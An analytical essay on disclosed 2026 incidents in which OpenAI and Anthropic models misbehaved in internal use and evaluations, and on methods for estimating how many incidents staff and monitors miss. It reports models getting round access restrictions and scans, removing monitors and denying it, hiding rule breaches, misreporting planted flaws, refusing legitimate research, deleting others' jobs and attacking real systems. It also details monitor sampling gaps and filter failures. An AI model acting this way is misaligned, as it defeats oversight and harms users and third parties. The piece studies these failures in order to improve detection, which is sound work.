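In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published enough about their own incidents for outsiders to trace some of them from misbehaviour to correction. Both companies describe in detail what the models did, but they seldom say who noticed first or how long it took.

### OpenAI's long-running model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, this use exposed failures that the company's tests had not caught. The model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user.

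In one case OpenAI had the model compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post the results only on Slack, the internal chat system, but the contest's instructions are to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access and then posted there. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. This was a test and not an employee's ordinary work, though OpenAI counts it among the lessons of internal use.

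In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. An automatic scan blocked the attempt, and the model worked around the scan. It described the workaround in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so anyone who read the comments could have seen the problem. But OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence isn't, so someone who approved one action at a time might have approved them all.

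OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long jobs, and trained them to remember better. It also added a monitor that reads a whole run and can pause it, and gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was an unjustified and unsuccessful attempt to get into computers assigned to other employees. Another was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. Employees whose work was on those machines might have rated these misses as more severe.

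The last step of the chain clearly worked, since OpenAI withdrew a tool its staff valued and changed it before restoring limited access. The middle steps are harder to judge. OpenAI says it found the problems because use was "limited and monitored", but doesn't say whether an employee or a program detected them, or after how many days. The new monitor also lets the user allow the model to continue after an alert. That user wants the job finished, and in Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, most people approved even dangerous commands.

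By 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz argues that monitoring isn't a lasting solution, because models will get better at escaping while the tendency to try remains. OpenAI also trained the model to behave better, which partly addresses his objection, but a few weeks without a serious incident can't show whether these safeguards will keep working.

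### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to give staff a new model as soon as the checks it ran during training looked good. For Mythos Preview it added a 24-hour review, described in the model's *System Card* (2026), during which only a small group could use the model. Teams ran about a dozen checks in parallel, such as replaying a week of real coding requests from staff and having security specialists press the model to steal company secrets. They found no sign of a consistent hidden goal, though they did see the model claim to have completed steps it hadn't. Wider internal use began on 24 February.

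Anthropic writes that the review missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in monitored use afterwards. Early versions published internal material against a user's wishes and searched for login details that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them. When a researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation, it shut down everyone else's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. In rare cases a version appeared to recognise that it had broken a rule and then tried to hide it. Staff use produced a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with these early versions.

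The company gives several reasons for the miss. Its automated auditor can't convincingly imitate very long working sessions, and the worst behaviour was so rare that finding it took a great many sessions. A small group of testers also couldn't produce the variety of situations that staff later did, and a one-day deadline pushed everyone to look for blatant failures. Staff use overcame most of these problems because there was so much of it, but it took place on Anthropic's real systems. The company admits that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first let staff use them.

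The system card separates what staff mentioned casually from what automated monitoring found. Staff most often complained that the final version kept working on a task when it should have waited for a person. They complained that earlier versions wrote dense, jargon-filled prose, refused legitimate research tasks, took too many notes when nearing the limit of the text they could hold, and referred to requests or data that didn't exist. They also praised the model for questioning wrong conclusions from the agents it supervised.

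Monitoring software found a different set of faults in the same period:

- attempts to get around restrictions, in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's replies;
- starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended, also in fewer than one in 10,000;
- clear dishonesty, in fewer than two in a million, such as planting a security flaw in a test copy of some software and reporting it as a discovery;
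- unauthorised transfers of data, also in fewer than two in a million;
- fewer than ten attempts to manipulate an AI judge that was marking the model's work.

Staff mostly complained about things that slowed them down, whereas many of the faults on the monitor's list helped the model finish the user's task. This fits the earlier argument that people overlook misbehaviour that gives them what they wanted. Rarity also explains part of the difference. At a rate of two per million replies, an employee whose agents produced 1,000 replies a day would come across one case about every 500 days, and would then have to recognise it.

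Anthropic thinks the persistence that annoyed staff is a common, milder form of the reckless behaviour in the severe incidents. If so, a complaint that seemed to be about taste was a sign of a rare danger, and a developer that classes such complaints as "style" would miss the connection.

Monitoring also missed things. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports two incidents in which the model deleted large numbers of jobs on a shared computing cluster. The software flagged the exchanges, but a later filter, tuned to look for the beginnings of a catastrophe, kept them from the researchers who review about 50 runs a week. Anthropic doesn't say who noticed the deletions, though the colleagues whose jobs were deleted could have noticed without monitoring. According to the update, people or other processes had often flagged dangerous actions independently of the monitoring, so the division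 in the system card is less clear than its headings suggest.

Anthropic corrected faults in Mythos Preview reasonably well. Staff post strange behaviour on the internal Slack and decide how much effort each case deserves, giving less to rare failures that have no clear route to serious harm. Anthropic changed the training several times in response and saw none of the most severe behaviour in the final version, although milder shortcuts remained. The whole process took no more than six weeks, from 24 February to the announcement on 7 April. Anthropic hasn't evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch subtler faults.

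Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, conclude that tests before deployment are still necessary but can't be the centre of control. They would give more weight to staged deployment, live monitoring and incident handling. One of their reasons is that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. Ordinary staff work avoids that weakness because it isn't a test. But Anthropic says in its risk update that staff use is less varied and less hostile than a good test, so it may not show behaviour that appears only in strange or extreme situations.

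### Breaches that nobody was watching

A cybersecurity test is one of those situations. In a typical exercise, the developer asks a model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. There is no user in the ordinary sense. Software starts thousands of runs, each of which can last for hours, and people usually look only at the score.

On 11–13 July, OpenAI agents in such a test attacked Hugging Face's real systems. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the test, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. An engineer reading along would have found plenty to report, but Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew where it came from. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging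 Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On the same day, it published its account of the long-running model, which praised limited and monitored use.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had left the connection open.

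Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The registry's security software removed the package automatically, but the removal did not lead anyone back to Claude. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed the intrusion.

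The evidence had been in Anthropic's logs for up to three months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had focused on the agents staff use and missed evaluations, especially those in other firms' environments. The company had watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally reviewed only a sample afterwards.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had skipped a set of logs, and staff found the incident in August, about seven months after it happened, while collecting material for METR to investigate. The company then searched some 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources. Software narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the four known incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring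 about breaches of the same kind but weaker evidence about unfamiliar faults, since the reviewer belonged to the same family as the models under review.

Anthropic also changed its reading of the evidence. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. After a longer study it concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong signs of being on the real internet, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said. So specialists misread the incidents at first, even with the full log in front of them. One of the company's new monitors would have made the same mistake, because it reads the model's reasoning, and in the Mythos 5 case that reasoning led it to classify the attack as harmless.

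Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 situation to see how often models would misbehave in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The company is cautious about these figures because the models said the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. Still, the figures suggest that the misbehaviour was common once the situation arose, but that the situation hardly ever arises in daily work. In the formula, p was high and s was close to zero, so Anthropic's staff could have used Mythos 5 for months without seeing the misbehaviour.

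On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, an outside tester, reported a further case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The model's internet access was a deliberate part of that test.

### Faults in the monitoring itself

OpenAI's autumn disclosures come from a company that was watching much more closely. Yeniçağ's *OpenAI’ın yapay zekâ modelleri, iki vakada güvenlik sistemlerini devre dışı bıraktı* mentions six incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 17 September, in which its systems hid mistakes, invented missing data or put files online without the user's permission.

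On 20 September an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot that it had no permission to use. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run went on for about two and a half hours. Detection had become fast, but stopping the run was slow. Staff had expected an automatic stop that never came, and confusion followed. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from scored attempts at tasks, and internal use of the models for 11 days.

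Two incidents in October affected the monitoring. The first was on 3 October. An employee had told GPT-6.1 Sol not to send messages while it worked, and the model applied this to the monitoring system's alerts as well, so the safety team didn't receive an alert it should have. On 6 October, GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor during a coding task and denied it when asked. Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them* reports that OpenAI rated the Astra incident highly critical, while Yeniçağ reports that neither incident was in the top class, so nothing stopped the models automatically. Both reports could be right if "highly critical" is one level below the top.

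When a model switches the monitoring off, the company depends on its users again. In the Astra case, asking the model did not help, and an employee would have had to check the code change directly. OpenAI has since updated the automatic reviewer that its staff must use with Codex so that it blocks attempts to disable this kind of monitoring.

### What developers test before staff get access

In December 2025, before these cases, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published answers from AI companies about their safety practices. The testing that companies said they required before broad internal deployment ranged from no formal requirements to the same effort as for a public release. Companies also differed on whether outside experts finished their tests before or after staff got the model.

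In response, OpenAI cited its framework for dangerous capabilities. Models that had reached the framework's "Critical" level, or were expected to, would need extra safeguards during development, whether or not the company planned to release them. OpenAI said it had no such models. This answer does little to address the problem with the long-running model, which was what it did with ordinary permissions over a long job.

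Anthropic has promised to repeat the review it introduced for Mythos Preview, rehearsing it on earlier versions and running more tests inside the tools staff use. It calls the first attempt a coarse check on the most acute risks. A one-day review is short for models like these. The test runs in the breaches each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the longest would not have finished in a day.

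OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, lists alignment tests and close monitoring as its measures for internal deployment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. Monitoring that broad would have covered the long-running model's work for staff, but it would not by itself have shortened the delay on 20 September.

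### The disclosed cases side by side

| Case | Who was using the model | Who or what noticed | How long it took | Where the chain held or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Staff with limited access, and an internal test | Monitored use; OpenAI doesn't say whether people or software | Not published | Tests missed it; the company acted |
| Mythos Preview: pushy behaviour, poor writing, needless refusals | Staff | Staff | Six weeks at most | Every step held |
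| Mythos Preview: hidden workarounds and dishonesty | Staff | Largely automated monitoring | Six weeks at most | Users seldom saw or recognised it; the company changed the training |
| Mythos Preview: mass deletion of jobs | Staff | Not published; a filter discarded the monitor's flags | Not published | Monitoring failed after detection |
| Hugging Face attack | Nobody; an automated test | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Nine days from the start until OpenAI made the link | Visibility failed |
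| Anthropic's first three breaches | Nobody; automated tests | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Up to three months | Visibility failed, then recognition |
| Anthropic's fourth breach | Nobody; an automated test | Staff collecting logs for METR | About seven months | Visibility failed; the first search missed it |
| OpenAI's training incident, 20 September | Nobody; a training run | Automated monitoring | 15 minutes, then about two and a half hours to stop the run | Detection held; the response was slow |
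| GPT-6 Astra removes a monitor | Staff | Not published | Not published | The model's answer misled whoever asked |

In these cases, staff use revealed faults that tests had missed, because staff gave the models many long, real jobs. Employees mostly reported problems that got in their way, and software found much of the rest. In tests with no user and little monitoring, severe misbehaviour went unnoticed for between nine days and seven months. The September incident shows that monitoring can catch such misbehaviour even when nobody is using the model.

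Nine cases are too few to calculate rates, and they come from only two companies. Google, Meta and xAI don't appear in the table, but they may still have had incidents. Anthropic learned of its own breaches only because it searched old logs after a competitor's embarrassment, and it has urged other developers to do the same. The table also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, so every form of detection looks better than it is. All nine cases involve agents, and none involves a user whom a chatbot flattered or made dependent, which fits what staff use the models for.

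Developers also decide which cases to publish, though this has begun to change at Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have had office space and access to internal systems since October, roughly equivalent to what the company's own risk assessors have. They can publish on incidents there without prior approval, apart from limited redactions for matters such as customer data.

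## Staff experience as evidence, and how to measure what it misses

Developers use staff reports to correct a model and cite staff experience as evidence that the model is safe. In its risk reports, Anthropic argues roughly that employees have used the model heavily for weeks, that they readily report odd behaviour, and that nobody has reported anything that looks like sabotage.

The value of that silence as evidence depends on how likely staff would have been to report a real fault. Suppose that, before anyone uses the model, there is a 50% chance it has a dangerous fault. If staff would report such a fault nine times out of ten, their silence lowers that chance to about 9%. If they would report it one time in ten, their silence lowers it only to about 47%. Other fields have ways to estimate how likely people are to report a real fault.

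### The channels in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 might do lasting damage from inside an organisation, for example by planting flaws in code or spoiling safety research. Anthropic called employees' ordinary use of the model "one of the main ways" it would detect such an attempt, especially in a new model's first days, when staff are more cautious with it. Employees report strange behaviour through the thumbs-down button in the chat app and on internal Slack channels. Software that checked Claude Code sessions was still at the pilot stage. METR, which reviewed the report, thought some of its conclusions about the reliability of monitoring might be overconfident.

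Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, repeats the paragraph on ordinary staff use almost word for word but omits the sentence that called it one of the main ways. The company doesn't explain the cut, which may just be editing, but its monitoring software had also grown a great deal in the meantime. For more than 90% of employees, a Claude model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code made. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second Claude model removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

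Anthropic argued that all the channels together would probably catch a model that attempted "a large number of actions strongly suggestive of sabotage", though it did not claim that any single channel gives strong assurance. It rated the same safeguards as weak against a model that quietly does poor work on safety research, because each poor result could pass for an ordinary mistake. It also said it had made only a "modest effort" to check how reliably people report bad behaviour, and was not confident that staff would report every important kind of problem.

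| Channel | Summer 2025 pilot | February 2026 | Still there if the model is never released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reports | One of the main ways to detect sabotage | Listed, but reliability hardly tested | Yes |
| Automated monitoring of staff use | Pilot stage | At least 10% of edits and commands, for most staff | Yes |
| Review of code changes | People, plus a limited AI pilot | People and an AI reviewer | Yes |
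| Reports from outside users | Thumbs-down, email, social media | The same, all voluntary | No |
| Study by independent researchers | Dozens of full-time equivalents | The same | Only by invitation |

By August, the automated pipeline had become Anthropic's main form of after-the-fact monitoring, according to Mowshowitz. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a computer security blog, lists how much of each kind of traffic one monitor sampled: 25% of the potentially consequential actions of common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools, and about 0.02% of everything else. If a model misbehaved 100 times in the second category, the monitor would have about an 18% chance of sampling at least one case. According to the blog, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk all fell in that category. At the end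 of August, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

The filter that screens the monitor's flags also discards real cases. Mowshowitz reports that it cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two of Anthropic's tests it discarded most of the real cases. If a monitor flags 91% of the bad actions it reads and the filter keeps 45% of those flags, reviewers can see only about 41% of the bad actions.

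### What an unreleased model loses

Anthropic has never watched outside customers for signs of sabotage and relies on them to report it. It takes reports through several routes, including an email address for safety problems, a form for security flaws, and bounties for people who find weaknesses. These outside reports still play a significant role in the company's argument. In February it wrote that it would expect to hear about a significant fraction of the most serious incidents from the people affected. It also pointed out that earlier models had behaved much the same in internal tests, in staff use and after release, and took this as a sign that its pre-release tests were fairly comprehensive.

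A developer can't make that comparison for a model like Model 2, because there is no release to compare with. It can reason from similar models that it did release, but less reliably as the internal model gets further ahead of them. The company can still invite outside testers, who may notice problems that staff miss. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes refused AI safety research tasks for dubious reasons. Anthropic had not noticed this, though its employees do such research every day. It considers the refusals rare in ordinary use and easy to get around, which may be why nobody inside reported them.

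### A survey of sixteen employees

Developers also ask staff directly. In February, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher, because a model with that ability might speed up AI development dangerously. Most of the automated tests no longer helped because the model scored near the top of them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had better tools built around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so.

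The respondents gave specific reasons. They said the model couldn't manage a week of loosely defined work by itself, didn't know which goals mattered most to the company, and had trouble finding simple solutions or changing a plan in response to new information. Their estimates of how much more productive it made them ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Earlier surveys, which focused on heavy users, gave higher figures. This time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and maintenance roles to make the group more representative. The result may therefore depend a good deal on whom a company asks.

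METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that this survey provides little evidence about the level of risk. METR, which saw the questions, had several objections:

- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same as if they had all put it at zero.
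- Sixteen people are few. Even if 17% of the technical staff thought replacement likely, there would be about a 5% chance that a random 16 included none of them.
- The survey opened by telling people that it was a main input for ruling a stricter tier of safeguards in or out. The key question stood in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought that this could push answers downwards.
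- Five people had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic wrote to them to clarify, and then counted them with the rest. METR had no reason to think it had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of those exchanges.

The follow-up could also move the total in only one direction, because anyone who had misread the question and answered "unlikely" by mistake got no message.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of use by people outside Anthropic, without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. If only staff could use a model, a reviewer would have no such public record, and the staff survey would count for more. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it didn't do so or remove anything.

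Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a point-by-point reply. The nearest thing is two corrections that METR expected it to make, which is why METR dropped the related criticisms from its updated review. First, one of the five people had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 chose "unlikely" after follow-up and one gave no direct answer. Second, Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the tool improvements the survey asked about.

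The August report included a new kind of evidence, a test called CoBench. It gives a model technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved and measures how many it can trace to their root cause. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. The score doesn't depend on anyone's impressions, although Anthropic chose the problems and the threshold. Staff opinion has also changed, and according to Mowshowitz, substantial numbers of engineers now say that a model could replace junior employees within several months.

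### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR doubted the survey partly because of its own research. In 2025, it published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial with 16 programmers working on large open-source projects they had contributed to for years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, typically about two hours each, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI tools.

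Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts whom METR asked for forecasts were further off, predicting savings of nearly 40%.

METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considered the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. The trial therefore missed the tasks where AI probably helped most, and METR thought the true gain was likely larger. The slowdown of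 early 2025 probably no longer holds, but the newer data don't show whether people have become better at judging how AI affects their own work.

The programmers in the trial misjudged their own speed, which is a different mistake from overlooking a deleted test. But they were present throughout the work, and anyone can check elapsed time against a clock. An employee who says that a model rarely cuts corners is estimating something much harder to observe. A developer that wants to know how often staff miss misbehaviour therefore has to measure it instead of asking them.

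### Capture and recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and later catching another batch. If a quarter of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

A developer can do the same with two ways of finding incidents. Suppose that staff report 20 incidents in a month, monitoring finds 60, and 15 appear on both lists. Monitoring found 15 of the 20 that staff reported, or 75%. If it finds 75% of all incidents, then its 60 are 75% of the total, and the total is 80. In general,

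estimated total = staff reports × monitoring finds / incidents found by both = 20 × 60 / 15 = 80

Staff reported 20 incidents and monitoring found 60, but 15 of these were the same, so the company knows of 65. The estimated total is 80, which means about 15 escaped both channels. Staff reported 15 of the 60 incidents that monitoring found, so their detection rate is about 25%. With figures this small, the true total could be anywhere from 65 to about 95 through chance alone.

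The method assumes that the two channels work independently and that every incident is equally easy to catch. Real incidents vary in how easy they are to catch, and those obvious to a person are often obvious to software. The hypothetical figures below produce the same two lists from many more incidents.

| | Obvious incidents | Subtle incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually happened | 40 | 160 | 200 |
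| Staff report | 16 (40%) | 4 (2.5%) | 20 |
| Monitoring finds | 36 (90%) | 24 (15%) | 60 |
| Both find, on average | 14.4 | 0.6 | 15 |

The formula still gives 80, but 200 incidents happened. Nearly all of the 15 that both staff and monitoring caught are obvious ones, so the overlap makes monitoring appear to catch 75% of incidents when it catches 30%. The same error appears if staff file a report because they saw a monitor's alert, since the report is then not an independent catch. A company should record who noticed an incident before the other channel had reported it.

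The estimate can also come out too high. Staff using Claude Mythos Preview mostly complained about obstruction, while monitoring mostly found hidden workarounds. Two channels that pick up different kinds of incident will have few in common. With only two shared incidents instead of 15, the formula would give an estimate of 600. A company would get a better estimate by applying the formula to one kind of misbehaviour at a time and agreeing beforehand on what counts as the same incident.

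Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected the same document or program. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) compared the available formulas and found that with too few inspectors, none was accurate enough and the estimates could be much too low. It recommended at least four inspectors. Staff reports and a monitor amount to two. A developer could add others, such as monitors built by a different company and people who read randomly chosen logs. The estimate is still best read as a minimum, because a fault that no inspector can see won't appear on any of their lists.

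### Planted faults

The other method is to plant a known number of incidents. Suppose a safety team secretly plants 50 harmless faults in ordinary staff work, and staff report 5 of them, or 10%. If staff also report 12 real faults in the same period, and real faults are as easy to notice as planted ones, those 12 are about 10% of the total, so about 120 real faults occurred.

This estimate is even rougher than the last. Finding 5 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%, which would put the real total between about 55 and 360. Planting more faults narrows the range, but planting too many changes the behaviour being measured. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for a target in cluttered pictures missed it 7% of the time when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% of the time when only one in 100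 did. An employee who meets a planted fault every day may start looking for them, and then the measured rate no longer describes the weeks without planted faults.

In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting errors in programs to estimate how many real errors testers had missed. Airport security software similarly inserts images of knives or bombs into X-rays of harmless bags and records whether screeners catch them. These methods depend on planted faults resembling real ones, but planted faults can be harder or easier to detect. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, found that hand-planted faults were harder to detect than real ones, whereas small changes made automatically behaved much like real faults. But engineers who invent faults tend to invent ones that engineers recognise. If planted faults are easier to notice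 than real ones, the true number is higher than the estimate of 120.

Anthropic already uses planted faults, but mostly to test its software. In Anthropic's February report, the monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial transcripts of subtle attacks, and all five real transcripts that researchers had edited to include sabotage. The company did not test the filter behind the monitor or the whole pipeline this way, and it published no such figure for staff. The closest it came was a later experiment with permission requests, but the paid testers were unfamiliar with the project and had no way to report anything odd.

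The safety team could test what employees miss by planting faults in an agent's work, for example by having the agent change a test's expected answer or claim to have run a check that it skipped. As precautions, the team would plant these faults only in a copy of the code that can't reach the shared version, tell staff that there are planted faults without saying where, and remove each one after a day. It would publish results only for groups, so that managers couldn't use them to rank people. To find out what staff miss outside coding, the team would also have to plant faults there, such as a chatbot's flattering advice about a quarrel.

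Unlike capture and recapture, planted faults can reveal a fault that both staff and monitors miss. But somebody has to think of a fault before planting it. If the safety team shares the staff's blind spot, it will leave out the same cases, so people outside the company should write some of the planted faults.

### What a company can change among its own staff

Good evidence from other fields supports making reporting easier and safer. In Portugal, Figueiras and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned groups of doctors to short educational visits about drug side effects. Reporting rose about tenfold compared with doctors who got no visit, though the effect was strongest in the first four months. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report their own mistakes without punishment. Naviair, which runs the country's air traffic control, received 980 reports in the following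 year, up from 15 the year before. Some of that rise must reflect minor events that people now bothered to report, but it is hard to explain without the change in the rules.

An AI company could add a button to its coding tool that attaches the log automatically, so that a report takes seconds instead of ten minutes. The promise not to blame people who report problems has to cover employees who broke a rule themselves, because they may be the only ones who know what happened. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which somebody had set an agent to work outside the company's logging, and the company learned of it only because the agent deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation, but it was written for whistleblowers and does little for an engineer who is merely embarrassed.

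There is also strong evidence for using reviewers who don't depend on the project. The best comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors were far less likely to pass a factory that broke the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. The evidence from AI companies consists of individual cases. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed, and METR's review led to the expected corrections in the survey. Both arrangements depended on Anthropic's consent. Inside a company,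 the equivalent of Gujarat's centrally paid auditors would be reviewers whose pay and promotion don't depend on the team that wants to ship the model.

The case for including non-technical users rests mostly on reasoning. They bring different tasks and probably different blind spots, but no published experiment has measured how many more faults they find. Giving them a coding agent would help little, since non-technical staff at OpenAI and Anthropic used theirs largely for code and data. They would have to use the model for weeks, as the public does, on the subjects people actually bring to chatbots. Even then, a small panel would find only common faults. If 200 people each hold 50 conversations, and 5% of these could lead to emotional dependence, only 500 conversations would test for that risk. A fault that appears in one of every 50 of those would show up about 10 times, but a fault that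 appears in one of every 1,000 would probably not show up at all.

Published counts of reports have the least evidence behind them, and they can mislead. In a 1996 study of hospital wards, Amy Edmondson found that nurses in better-led units had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because they were more willing to report them. A reader who saw only those rates would have judged the better-led wards to be worse. Publishing a count without context may also give managers a reason to want fewer reports.

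*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends what companies should publish about the capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance of models they use internally. It also weighs the risks of publishing, such as revealing weak safeguards. Under usage and safeguards, a developer could report how many staff used the model, how many incidents each channel found first, how many incidents more than one channel found, and what share of planted faults staff reported. This last figure, the detection rate, matters most because twelve reports from staff who catch 10% of planted faults suggest ten times as many incidents as twelve reports from staff who catch all of them.
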